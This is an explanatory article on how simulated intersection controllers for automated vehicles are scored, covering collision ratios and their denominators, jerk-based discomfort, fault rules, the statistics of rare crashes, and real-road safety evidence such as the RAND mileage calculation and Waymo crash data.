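# Measuring automated-vehicle control at intersections: collision ratio, average speed and jerk-based discomfort

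## How intersection controllers are tested and scored

An intersection controller is an algorithm that sets the acceleration of automated vehicles as they approach and cross an intersection, and in some designs also the order in which they cross. It has to keep vehicles apart in the conflict zone, the area where their paths cross, and should not delay them longer than that requires. Zhong, Nejad and Lee (2020) count 16 points where two paths meet at an ordinary four-way junction in their survey *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management*. Traffic lights deal with these points by letting groups of vehicles through in turn. Automated vehicles that exchange data by radio can be let through individually, and can in principle cross without stopping.

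Researchers test intersection controllers mostly in simulation. Three common measures for comparing them are how many vehicles collided, how fast the traffic moved, and how rough the ride was.

### One vehicle in traffic, or a coordinated group

In the simplest setting, a single automated vehicle, the ego vehicle, has to pick a gap in traffic that its controller can observe but not control. The other vehicles usually represent human drivers. *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a minimal version of this test, with one controlled vehicle and four others that go straight ahead at constant speed. A run ends when the ego vehicle is 30 m past the centre, when it comes within half a metre of another vehicle, or after 20 seconds. The simulation treats vehicles as points, so real cars would have collided well before reaching the half-metre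 threshold.

At the other extreme, every vehicle is a connected and automated vehicle (CAV), which exchanges data with other vehicles or with a roadside coordinator, and the intersection has no traffic lights. Vehicles don't have to guess each other's intentions, but two linked problems remain, which Abbas-Turki, Mualla and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Intersection Management*, call scheduling (the order in which vehicles cross) and motion control (the speed profile that brings each vehicle to the conflict zone at its turn). The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of vehicles. If vehicles may not overtake within a lane, it is the factorial of the total number of vehicles divided by the product of the factorials of the number in each lane. Three vehicles in each of four lanes give 12!/(3!)⁴ = 369,600 orders, and each new arrival can change which order is best. Most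 published schemes therefore use first come, first served, as Zhong and colleagues found.

A vehicle can give way to the one crossing before it in several ways. Under a stop-and-go rule, it waits until the other vehicle has left the conflict zone. Under a reservation scheme, it books a time slot and adjusts its speed to arrive on time. In a virtual platoon, it keeps its distance from the other vehicle, which is on a different road, as if that vehicle were ahead in the same lane.

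Many tests fall between controlling a lone ego vehicle and controlling a full group of CAVs. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) have a roadside computer control one to three CAVs in a scene with five vehicles and up to three pedestrians. The setting affects how to read a score. Average speed in an ego-vehicle test describes one car's trip, but when a controller steers all the traffic, it also includes the vehicles that had to wait so that others could go.

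### A simulated test, step by step

*Density-Aware Federated Imitation Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Unsignalized Intersection* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) uses a fairly typical set-up for a group of CAVs. Vehicles approach from four directions on lanes 150 m long and go straight across. They enter at 10 m/s (36 km/h), travel at between 6 and 13 m/s, and accelerate or brake at no more than 3 m/s². Because vehicles cannot travel slower than 6 m/s, they cannot stop and wait, and average speed can vary only within a narrow band.

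Traffic demand, the number of vehicles that want to enter per lane per hour, ranges from 300 to 2,100. Arrivals follow a Poisson process, in which vehicles arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate. If that rate is λ per second, the probability of exactly g arrivals in t seconds is (λt)^g · e^(−λt) / g!. A demand of 900 vehicles per hour gives λ = 0.25, or one vehicle every 4 seconds on average, but about 22% of the gaps are shorter than one second. At 2,100 vehicles per hour, the average gap is 1.7 seconds and about 44% are shorter than one second. A controller that handles evenly spaced traffic may fail when vehicles arrive this close together.

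Time advances in small steps. Wu and colleagues use 0.1 s. A step of one fiftieth of a second drives the simulator that Dresner and Stone, in *Multiagent Traffic Management*, described in 2004, when they introduced the reservation scheme. Each step of their simulator repeats the same cycle:

1. New vehicles appear at random on the approach roads.
2. Each vehicle receives the distance to the car in front.
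3. Each vehicle's driving program accelerates, brakes or holds its speed.
4. The simulator updates every position and speed.
5. Vehicles that have completed their trip leave the simulation, and their delay goes into the totals.

The simulator does not create a vehicle that would start within one second or one metre of the car ahead, so in heavy traffic fewer vehicles enter than the nominal demand.

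Four quantities describe a simulated vehicle's motion. Position is where the vehicle is along its lane, in metres. Speed is the rate of change of position, and acceleration is the rate of change of speed, which is negative during braking. Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration, in metres per second cubed, and is roughly the lurch felt when the brakes engage. In a time step of length T, a vehicle with speed v and acceleration a moves forward by v·T + ½·a·T², and its speed changes by a·T.

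Suppose a car is 50 m from the conflict zone and travelling at 10 m/s, with a time step of 0.1 s. If its controller goes from no braking to braking at 3 m/s² in a single step, the jerk is −3/0.1 = −30 m/s³ in that step and zero while the braking stays constant. After one second the car has slowed to 7 m/s and covered 8.5 m. If the controller instead reaches the same braking by adding 0.3 m/s² in each of ten steps, the jerk is only −3 m/s³ throughout. But after one second the car is still travelling at 8.35 m/s and has covered 9.4 m, so it is closer to the conflict zone and moving faster than the car that braked abruptly.

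Tests also differ in how they end. Dresner and Stone let traffic flow continuously for up to a million steps, or about five and a half hours of simulated time. Tests of learned controllers more often consist of episodes, which are short runs with a fixed set of vehicles. In *Centralized Cooperation for Connected and Automated Vehicles at Intersections* (Guan, Ren and colleagues, 2019), eight vehicles start from random positions and the episode lasts until all have crossed or two have collided. Guan and colleagues based their main comparison on 10 episodes, while *IntNet* (2026) used 100 and Yu and colleagues used 10,000.

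A test run can continue after a crash. In *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026), the simulator returns both vehicles to randomly chosen entry points with new speeds and routes. Tests also need a rule for overly cautious controllers, because a vehicle can avoid crashing in the conflict zone by never entering it. *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2026) limits each episode to 50 steps and counts it as a failure if any vehicle has not crossed by then.

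### Where the three metrics came from

Wu and colleagues report three numbers for each controller. The collision ratio is the number of collisions divided by the number of vehicles. Average speed is the length of the road divided by a vehicle's travel time, averaged over all vehicles. Squared-jerk discomfort is a vehicle's squared jerk summed over time, again averaged over all vehicles.

The speed measure comes from work on delay. In Dresner and Stone's reservation scheme, a vehicle sends the intersection its expected arrival time, speed and size. The intersection simulates the crossing on a grid of tiles and rejects the request if the vehicle would occupy a tile that another vehicle has already reserved for that moment. Dresner and Stone scored intersections by delay, the actual travel time minus the travel time on an empty road. An overpass, where no vehicle has to slow down, has zero delay.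 In light traffic with one lane per direction, the reservation scheme averaged a delay of 0.016 seconds, against 5.8 seconds for a traffic light with a 20-second cycle. Average speed over a fixed length of road gives much the same information because it falls as delay grows. This work did not consider comfort, and cars in the simulator brake at 15 m/s², about one and a half times the acceleration of gravity.

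The use of jerk in this field came from optimal control, the branch of mathematics that looks for the best way to steer a system over time. In *Decentralized Optimal Control for Connected Automated Vehicles at Intersections*, Zhang, Malikopoulos and Cassandras (2017) have each CAV minimise its squared acceleration on the 400 m approach, as a proxy for fuel consumption, which rises with it. Inside the 30 m square where paths cross, each CAV minimises squared jerk as a measure of passenger discomfort, which becomes a concern once vehicles turn left and right. Both problems have exact solutions, in which the best acceleration changes linearly with time on the approach and follows a cubic curve in the square. Wu and colleagues cite this work for their own discomfort measure, but they compute squared jerk afterwards, to score a controller trained on a different objective.

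Measuring delay and jerk did not require counting crashes. Crash counts came in with reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm improves by trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward. The reward in Guan and colleagues is −50 for a collision, −1 for every time step, +10 when a vehicle gets through and +50 when all eight have done so. A collision therefore carries the same penalty as 50 time steps, or five seconds, of waiting. After 20 rounds of training, the vehicles still head for the centre at almost unchanged speed, and two of them crash in the episode that the paper shows. After 500 rounds, the controller shown brings all eight across. Because the method learns from its crashes, an obvious measure is how many still happen at the end of training.

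Not all studies use collision ratio, average speed and discomfort together. *IntNet* mainly uses the share of episodes in which all vehicles arrive and the share with a collision, and *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* adds average travel time. Neither lists a comfort measure among its main metrics.

### Collision avoidance as a constraint and as a measured result

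An optimisation method can include collision avoidance as a constraint, a condition that every admissible solution must satisfy. Zhang and colleagues let a vehicle whose path crosses that of an earlier one enter the square only when the earlier one leaves, and they require vehicles in the same lane to stay at least 10 m apart. If a solution exists and the vehicles move as the equations prescribe, these constraints guarantee a collision ratio of zero. A zero in the results table therefore confirms that the program works as intended, but it is not evidence that this controller is safer than another one.

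Zhang and colleagues leave the 10 m gap out of the optimisation problem for the approach because including it makes the mathematics much harder. They rely instead on separate conditions under which the gap holds anyway. They also assume that each vehicle has the information it needs, and leave errors and delays in that information to later research. Reservation schemes have the same weakness, because a vehicle that misses its slot can cause a collision. Abbas-Turki and colleagues describe remedies such as time buffers and larger tiles, but these lengthen the interval between vehicles and so reduce the gain in speed.

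*A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) tests a protocol whose collision ratio is zero as long as vehicles follow it. To see what happens when one doesn't, Dresner and Stone made a vehicle stop dead at a random place in the intersection and watched for 60 seconds. With no countermeasures, an average of 27.9 vehicles crashed when each approach had three lanes, and 90.9 when it had six. When the intersection stopped granting reservations and warned every vehicle, the averages fell to 1.36 and 1.77, including the stopped vehicle.

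A learned controller offers no such guarantee, so its collision ratio is an empirical result. Wu and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate a set of hand-written collision-avoidance rules. In one experiment, they discarded between 1% and 10% of the training examples, and the networks on their own had collision ratios of 36% to 44%. When the vehicles instead used the average of the network's output and the rules' output, the ratio was zero in every case. That zero is also an empirical result, because averaging the outputs does not rule out collisions, and other traffic might have produced one.

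Whether a controller penalises collision risk or forbids collisions does not depend only on whether it uses learning or optimisation. Guan and colleagues' conventional comparison method is a form of model predictive control (MPC), which solves a new optimisation problem over a short horizon at every step. It treats the danger of collision as a penalty, not a constraint. For two vehicles on crossing paths, the penalty is 1,000 · e^(−0.005·(d₁² + d₂²)), where d₁ and d₂ are their distances in metres from the crossing point. It is about 0.1 when both vehicles are 30 m away, 368 when both are at 10 m, and at most 1,000, when both are at the crossing point. The optimiser weighs this penalty against deviations from the desired speed and against hard acceleration, so the formulation discourages collisions but does not rule them out.

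*Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026) compares the collision rates of model predictive control (MPC), a learned controller and a combination of the two. The combination had the lowest rate. The difference in collision rate between MPC alone and the learned controller alone was not statistically significant, although MPC completed more crossings.

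Reported collision and failure rates for learned controllers span several orders of magnitude, and much of that spread may come from differences between the tests. In *BAP-SRL* (2026), which covers intersections with both automated and human-driven vehicles, the best controller collided in 9% of cases, against roughly 23% and 34% for two established methods. Yu and colleagues report failure rates of 0.01% to 0.03% for their roadside system, or one to three failures per 10,000 episodes, and 5.31% for Autoware, an open-source driving system, in the same scene with one controlled vehicle.

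## The collision ratio: what is counted and what it is divided by

Wu and colleagues calculate the collision ratio as r = n / N, where n is the number of collisions and N is the number of vehicles. Three collisions among 300 vehicles give a ratio of 1%. Papers differ on what counts as a collision, and many divide by something other than the number of vehicles.

### Vehicles, episodes, kilometres and time steps

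*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three other versions of the collision ratio for controllers that learn to drive in a simulated town: the percentage of episodes with a collision, collisions per kilometre and collisions per 1,000 time steps.

Converting a collision ratio from one denominator to another requires details of the test, such as demand and lane length. In Wu and colleagues' set-up, a demand of 900 vehicles per lane per hour brings in one vehicle per second on average. A ratio of 1%, or one collision per 100 vehicles, then means one collision every 100 seconds, which is one per 1,000 time steps of 0.1 s, or one per 15 km driven on 150 m lanes. If demand rises to 2,100 vehicles per lane per hour and the ratio stays at 1%, there are 2.3 collisions per 1,000 time steps. If the lanes are twice as long, the number of collisions per kilometre halves.

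The number of vehicles in an episode affects the collision ratio even more. If each vehicle has an independent 1% risk of crashing, the chance that at least one of n vehicles crashes is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 2.0% for two vehicles, 9.6% for ten and 39.5% for fifty. The same controller could therefore have a collision ratio of 1% in a paper that divides by vehicles and nearly 10% in a paper that divides by ten-vehicle episodes. In practice the risks are not independent, because a crash between vehicles involves at least two of them. If 1% of vehicles crash, always in pairs, a ten-vehicle episode has 0.05 crashes on average, and about 5% of episodes contain one.

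Changing the denominator can also reverse a ranking. The table shows end-of-training figures, averaged over three runs, for four of the twelve controllers that Huang and colleagues compared.

| Controller | Distance per episode | Episodes with a collision | Collisions per km | Collisions per 1,000 time steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-SR | 53 m | 2.4% | 42.7 | 0.19 |
| TIRL-SAC | 14 m | 8.3% | 130.8 | 3.03 |
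| DriveVLM-RL | 1,347 m | 19.0% | 1.6 | 0.36 |
| Revolve-auto | 1,284 m | 93.0% | 0.8 | 0.28 |

Of the twelve controllers, Revolve-auto has the worst collision figure per episode and the best per kilometre. VLM-SR is best per episode and per time step, but it barely moves, averaging 1.5 km/h. TIRL-SAC, which was trained with only a collision penalty as its reward, also mostly stays still.

The collision rate also depends on how it is averaged. TIRL-SAC collides in 8.3% of episodes and covers 14 m per episode, which gives about 6 collisions per kilometre, not 131. Huang and colleagues probably calculated a rate for each stretch of the log and then averaged those rates. Stretches in which the car barely moves would then weigh heavily, because a crash after 5 m counts as 200 collisions per kilometre.

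### Counting a crash between two cars

Wu and colleagues do not state whether a crash between two cars counts once or twice. In a test with ten vehicles and one such crash, the ratio is 10% if n counts crashes and 20% if it counts crashed vehicles. In a pile-up, n could also count contacts. If car A hits car B and pushes it into car C, there is one crash with two contacts and three crashed vehicles.

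The ambiguity makes a large difference to the results of Wu and colleagues' neural networks, which on their own had collision ratios of up to 44%. A 44% ratio means that 88% of the vehicles crashed if n counted each crash once and no vehicle crashed more than once, or that 44% did if n counted vehicles.

A program that checks for contact at every time step can also count the same crash several times. Suppose two vehicles, each a square of 2 m by 2 m, reach the crossing point of their paths together at 10 m/s and drive on through each other. They overlap for 0.4 seconds, which is three or four steps of 0.1 s. Unless the program keeps track of which pairs have already collided, it records three or four collisions. None of these choices affects a ratio of zero, but they can all change the difference between the ratios of two controllers whose vehicles crash.

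### How a simulator detects contact

If a simulator treats vehicles as points, no single collision distance is right, because cars are longer than they are wide. The test car in *AETHER*, a simulator that rebuilds recorded street scenes in three dimensions, is 4.08 m long and 1.73 m wide. Two such cars touch nose to tail when their centres are 4.08 m apart, and side by side when their centres are 1.73 m apart.

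Drawing a circle around each car has the same weakness. A circle that covers the whole car has a radius of 2.2 m, so two cars count as colliding when their centres are less than 4.4 m apart, even if they are passing safely in neighbouring lanes with 3.5 m between their centres. If the circle is only as wide as the car, two cars can overlap by more than 2 m nose to tail before the program reports a collision.

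A more accurate test uses an oriented box, which is a rectangle of the car's size that turns with the car. Two rectangles are apart if a straight line fits between them, and only lines parallel to one of their sides need to be checked. For two of these cars on paths that cross at right angles, the boxes overlap when both centres are within 2.9 m of the crossing point. Halfway through a left turn, at 45 degrees to its original direction, the car reaches 2.05 m to either side of its centre. A box that still points straight ahead reaches only 0.87 m, so the program would miss contacts during left turns, which are what make intersections difficult.

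Checking for collisions only at each time step can miss brief ones. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, use steps of 0.25 s, in which a car at 10 m/s moves 2.5 m. If one car reaches the crossing point 4 m behind the other, the two overlap for only 0.18 s, which can fall between two checks. Li and colleagues avoid this by testing the area each vehicle sweeps between steps.

### What happens after contact

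Simulators usually do not model crash damage, so the program must include a rule for what happens after a collision. It can end the episode (as Li and colleagues do), return the crashed vehicles to the entry roads, delete them, or let them drive on through each other.

Suppose the first two of eight vehicles crash. If the episode ends there, the ratio is one collision among eight vehicles, or 12.5%, and the other six count as safe although they never reached the conflict zone. If the episode continues and four of those six crash in two pairs, the ratio is 37.5%. If the program deletes the first pair, the others cross an emptier intersection. On a real road the wreck stays in place and other vehicles can hit it, as they did in Dresner and Stone's test with a stopped vehicle. Ending the episode or deleting the crashed vehicles leaves out those later crashes.

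### Errors in the count

A simulator can produce collisions that the driving didn't cause. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded human drives in their simulator. When the movements were exact, the recorded car never collided. When they rounded each movement to the nearest of a fixed set of values, as their controllers have to do, the car drifted from its recorded path by about 10 cm on average and collided in 0.4% of scenarios. Differences of a few tenths of a percentage point in collision ratio between controllers can therefore depend on how finely the simulator represents motion.

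Some papers report a "collision rate" from open-loop tests, in which the car does not drive. A planner proposes a path for the next few seconds, and a program checks whether that path would run into the recorded positions of other road users. *DriveMamba* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 0.13% for its own planner on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives. For ST-P3, an earlier planner, it lists 0.23% over one second, 0.62% over two and 1.27% over three, averaging 0.71%. Li and colleagues ran four other planners on 20 scenes from the same dataset and found that between 7.8% and 11.6% of planned positions hit another road user. The planners and scenes differ, but a gap of more than tenfold probably also reflects how each program tests for overlap and what it divides by.

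The largest error these papers identify comes from recorded traffic that cannot react to the car under test. Li and colleagues found that this traffic adds many rear-end collisions to the count. Whether such collisions should be counted depends on what the ratio is for.

### From a lower ratio to a safer controller

Authors usually report a collision ratio to argue that the controller with the lower ratio is safer. This inference depends on four premises. Both controllers must have had the same exposure to danger, and their collisions must have been equally harmful. The controllers themselves must have caused the collisions that happened and prevented those that did not. Other road users must have behaved roughly as real ones would.

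### Equal exposure

The premise of equal exposure can fail, as it does for TIRL-SAC, because a car that covers 14 m meets little traffic. Exposure can also differ between controllers that drive equally far, if they face different amounts of traffic. Ten vehicles that cross at the same time form 45 pairs that could collide, and twenty vehicles form 190. If every pair has the same small chance of crashing, doubling the number of vehicles roughly doubles the number of collisions per vehicle. Wu and colleagues trained a controller at each of four levels of traffic demand, and the only one that had any collisions was the one trained in light traffic, when they tested it in heavy traffic. A low collision ratio in light traffic is therefore weak evidence that the ratio will be low in heavy traffic.

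The choice of scenes also affects the collision ratio. Cornelisse and colleagues first tested their controllers on 10,000 randomly chosen recorded scenarios, then on the 200 in which the recorded car's path crossed those of others most often. The at-fault collision rate of the same controllers rose from about 0.7% to between 2.1% and 2.8%, so two controllers are comparable only if they are tested on the same scenes.

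### Equal harm

A collision ratio gives a gentle bump the same weight as a fatal crash. Cornelisse and colleagues measure severity by the change in velocity at impact, Δv, which is a strong predictor of injury in crashes between vehicles. For the vehicle under test,

Δv = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × (1 + e) × u,

where m₁ is its own mass, m₂ is the mass of the other road user, and u is the speed at which the two approach each other along the line between their centres. The constant e, set at 0.1, describes how much they bounce apart. A car that runs into the back of a stationary car of equal mass at 10 m/s has a Δv of 5.5 m/s. If the car in front is moving away at 9 m/s, the Δv is only 0.55 m/s. Both crashes add one to n.

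Cornelisse and colleagues compared two controllers trained by self-play, in which a controller learns by driving among copies of itself. One was also penalized for departing from the style of a small sample of human driving. In 10,000 scenarios it had 62 at-fault collisions, against 213 for the other. The average Δv differed little, at 1.78 and 2.10 m/s. But the risk of serious injury rises steeply above a Δv of 15 mph (6.7 m/s), and only 2.0% of the penalized controller's collisions exceeded that level, against 23.3% of the other's. The count alone therefore understates the difference between the controllers. The number of severe crashes is less certain, because these percentages do not give whole numbers of crashes out of 62 and 213. Cornelisse and colleagues probably calculated them on a subset.

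Measuring Δv only for the vehicle under test also leaves out the danger to the people it hits, because it describes only the danger to the vehicle's occupants. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, the car's Δv is about 0.5 m/s, which would make this one of the mildest collisions in the test. The pedestrian's Δv is about 10.5 m/s.

Severity figures also depend on the denominator. Huang and colleagues report the speed at the moment of impact. In testing, they average it over actual collisions and find 1.75 km/h for their controller, against 10.09 km/h for the strongest comparable method. During training, they average it over all time steps and enter zero whenever there is no collision. Their controller's training figure of 0.004 km/h is therefore almost useless for judging how severe its collisions are.

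### The controller's own doing

Researchers separate a controller's mistakes from those of others with a rule for assigning fault. Cornelisse and colleagues adopt one from NAVSIM, a driving benchmark. The vehicle under test is at fault if, at the moment of impact, the other vehicle is in front of it and it is moving towards that vehicle. Li and colleagues hold the vehicle under test at fault unless it is stationary or a faster vehicle hits it from behind.

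The two rules assign fault differently when another car hits the door of a moving ego vehicle, a common type of intersection crash. Under Li and colleagues' rule, the ego vehicle is at fault because it was moving and the other car did not come from behind. Under the NAVSIM rule, it is not at fault because the other car was beside it. Neither rule takes the right of way into account. Li and colleagues' rule is therefore right if the ego vehicle pulled out of a side road and was hit by a car with the right of way, but wrong if the ego vehicle had the right of way and the other car ignored a stop sign. The NAVSIM rule is wrong in the first case and right in the second. To compare at-fault collisions at intersections, a study needs a rule that includes the right of way.

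Even a collision that is the ego vehicle's fault may be caused by the simulator. Li and colleagues tested systems that drive from camera images, and the simulator's images become less reliable as the car leaves the path along which the original images were recorded. They therefore mark each step as trusted or not, depending on how far the car has strayed from that path. With traffic that reacts to the ego vehicle, 64% of at-fault collisions happened in trusted steps. The other 36% may be due to unreliable images as much as to the system's driving.

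An automated car can also have a low collision ratio because other drivers brake to avoid it. In *Probabilistic Decision-Making at Road Intersections*, Barbier, Laugier and colleagues (2018) simulated an automated car meeting one other car at a crossroads. The other car could react and brake, so they saw few collisions even when the automated car behaved badly. They therefore also failed any 20-second run in which the automated car stopped inside the intersection, took too long, gave a rough ride, or entered less than four seconds ahead of the other car.

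Each configuration of the controller went through 800 tests. One configuration entered with too short a gap in 19% of the tests in which it had to give way, and stopped inside the intersection in 3% to 4% of tests. The baseline, the simulator's built-in driver model, entered with too short a gap in 52% of the tests in which the other car had to yield. This is legal, but safe only if the other driver does yield. These figures show how much risky behaviour can accompany a low collision count, but not how often the other car had to prevent a crash, because the four-second threshold marks gaps that alarm passengers.

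### Realistic road users

The other vehicles in a simulation can be replayed or reactive. Replayed vehicles repeat recorded movements regardless of what the car under test does. Reactive vehicles respond to it, for example by braking when it is in their way.

Li and colleagues measured how much this changes the count by running four driving systems through 55 recorded scenes. They ran 656 pairs, each with the same starting conditions and one run for each kind of traffic. The reactive vehicles follow their recorded path and speed until something blocks them, then brake according to a standard car-following model.

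Collisions that were not the ego vehicle's fault fell from 195 with replayed traffic to 9 with reactive traffic, a drop of 0.28 per pair of runs (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.38). Under replay, 98% of the not-at-fault collisions with vehicles were rear-end collisions. In a typical case, the ego vehicle drives more slowly than the car that made the recording, and the vehicle behind keeps to its recorded speed and hits it. Sudden braking explains few of these crashes, since the ego vehicle braked harder than 4 m/s² in the two seconds before impact in only 6% of them.

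At-fault collisions rose from 113 to 139, or by 0.04 per pair, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. Li and colleagues state in their abstract that replay undercounts the collisions the ego vehicle causes, but this result does not establish that, because the interval includes zero. There is much stronger evidence that replay adds collisions that are not the ego vehicle's fault.

The type of traffic can also change which system looks safest. When at-fault and not-at-fault collisions are added together, VAD has the lowest total of the four systems with replayed traffic (70, against 78 to 82 for the others) and the highest with reactive traffic (46, against 29 to 40). The differences under replay are small enough to be chance. But VAD had the most at-fault collisions in both settings, and the replay totals didn't show this because replay added more rear-end collisions to the other systems' totals.

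Reactive traffic has the opposite weakness. Li and colleagues' vehicles brake at up to 9 m/s² when they are about to hit something, and they never change lanes. They may prevent crashes that a distracted driver would not, the effect Barbier and colleagues described. Li and colleagues have not compared their traffic with real driving. When they replaced it with three simple car-following vehicles, whether a run ended in a collision changed in about half of all cases, compared with 5% to 6% when they repeated the test unchanged. Because the replacement altered the amount of traffic as well as its behaviour, the result gives an upper limit on how much the choice of driver model matters.

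## What a low or zero collision ratio can show

A collision ratio is an estimate from a limited number of crossings, so chance affects it even when the count is fair and the traffic is realistic. The effect is largest for good controllers, because they have few collisions.

### Zero collisions

If a vehicle has the same probability p of colliding at each crossing, and crossings are independent, the probability of completing n crossings without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 crossings, this probability is 4.9% if p is 1% and 22% if p is 0.5%. By convention, statisticians reject a value of p that would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time, so 300 crossings without a collision rule out ratios above about 1%, but not 0.5% or 0.1%.

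In general, after n independent crossings without a collision, the upper limit on the collision ratio is about 3/n with 95% confidence (the rule of three). The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the limit p, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. With one collision the limit is about 4.7/n, and with two it is 6.3/n. In 300 crossings, one collision raises the limit from 1.0% to 1.6%, so zero collisions is only slightly better evidence than one.

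Applied to whole episodes, the rule shows that small tests can establish little. Guan and colleagues' main comparison used 10 episodes, and even if none of them had a collision, the rule would allow a collision rate of up to 26%. The limit would be 3% with the 100 episodes of *IntNet* and 0.03% with 10,000.

### Telling two low ratios apart

Comparing two controllers takes many more crossings than setting a limit for one. If their true collision ratios are p₁ and p₂, each controller needs about

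n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

crossings. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the controllers are equally safe. The 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that exists, at 80%.

| True collision ratios | Crossings needed per controller |
|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,000 |
| 1% and 0.9% | 148,000 |

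If two controllers with true collision ratios of 1% and 0.5% each make only 300 crossings, the worse one will have fewer collisions about 17% of the time and the same number about 15% of the time. Running both through identical traffic usually reduces the number of crossings needed to tell them apart, because much of the random variation then affects both equally.

Even 10,000 episodes may not be enough to tell two very good systems apart. Yu, Wang and colleagues report failure rates of 0.01% and 0.03%, which correspond to one and three failures. If two equally reliable systems had four failures in total, the split would be three to one or more uneven 62.5% of the time. Autoware's failure rate of 5.31%, or 531 failures, is far too high for chance to explain the difference.

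### Vehicles in the same run

These calculations assume independent crossings, but vehicles in one simulation run share the same traffic. A long queue or a wreck in the conflict zone raises the risk for all of them. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two vehicles in the same run, N vehicles in runs of m vehicles each carry about as much information as

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones.

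If a test has 300 vehicles in six runs of 50 and ρ is zero, the vehicles count as 300 independent observations. If ρ is 0.1, they count as only 51, and a test without collisions rules out only ratios above about 6%. If all vehicles in a run always have the same outcome, there are only six observations, and a test without collisions is compatible with collisions in up to 39% of runs. Such a test also gives no information about ρ, so the cautious choice is to count runs instead of vehicles.

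Many short runs with different random arrivals give more independent evidence than one long run, but each short run starts from an empty intersection, so queues have less time to build up. Repeating a run with the same arrivals adds no evidence if the controller has no random element.

### Failure-free miles on real roads

Serious crashes on public roads are much rarer than collisions in most simulations. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles.

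Their first calculation is the exact form of the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than the benchmark, automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are better than human drivers would take much longer. If their true rate were 20% lower, a test with 80% power would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. If it were 5% lower, the test would take 215 billion miles. Detecting a 20% improvement would take less driving for less serious events, at 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes.

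The precision of such an estimate depends on the number of events, not on the distance. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, takes (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 events, whatever the rate. In a simulation with a 1% collision ratio, observing 96 collisions takes about 9,600 crossings, and a lower ratio would require more.

Derek Jones, who writes about evidence-based software engineering, objected to the RAND calculation's assumption of only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving one hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the RAND calculation concerns the decision to allow cars onto the roads in large numbers, which comes before a large fleet has a record. He compared it to certifying a new type of airliner, where the good record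 of earlier types does not show whether the new type is one of the rare bad ones.

### Evidence from before the road test

The RAND calculation uses mileage as the only evidence, although developers have other reasons to think a car is safe before they put it on the road. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses Bayesian inference to include those reasons. This method starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates the probabilities as test results come in. After a test with few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the starting probabilities, and assessors can rarely justify a complete set.

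Zhao and colleagues therefore ask the assessor for much less. The assessor states a probability θ that the car has already met an engineering goal, a failure rate of ε or lower, and a floor below which no car's failure rate can fall. Of all the starting probabilities that fit these statements, the method uses the set that leads to the lowest final confidence. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is below a required value p is then

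θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose p is the human fatality rate from the RAND report and the goal is a rate 100 times lower. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the car meets the goal reaches 95% confidence after 69 million miles without a death. One who starts at 50% needs 273 million miles, almost the same as in the RAND calculation, and one who starts at 10% needs 476 million. Prior evidence can therefore shorten the test, but an assessor with little initial confidence needs more miles than RAND calculated.

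A single death can also make the shortcut much less useful. Suppose one death occurs and the floor is one death per 10¹⁵ miles, which Zhao and colleagues suggest as an example. The assessor who began at 90% then needs about 1.6 billion miles, because the most pessimistic starting probabilities imply that a car that had met its goal would almost certainly not have had this crash.

A proof that an intersection controller's constraints prevent collisions is prior evidence of this kind. θ would then be the assessor's confidence that the proof's assumptions, such as reliable radio messages, hold on a real road. Both calculations also assume a constant failure rate, but software updates and new locations can change it.

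### What a driverless fleet has recorded

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. According to its own analysis of crash reports, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. These counts include crashes that other drivers caused.

Intersection crashes account for the largest part of the reduction, 389 of the 841 injury crashes avoided. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with vehicles on crossing paths, 96% fewer than the 404 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Fifteen crashes are enough to establish a difference this large. The 95% interval for a count of 15 is 8.4 to 24.7, so the reduction is between 94% and 98% if the human figure is exact. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*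 (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) had found the same 96% reduction after 56.7 million miles, with an interval from 87% to 99%.

Rear-end crashes fell by only 48%, from 169 to 88. They now account for almost half of all injury crashes involving Waymo's cars, while intersection crashes account for 8%.

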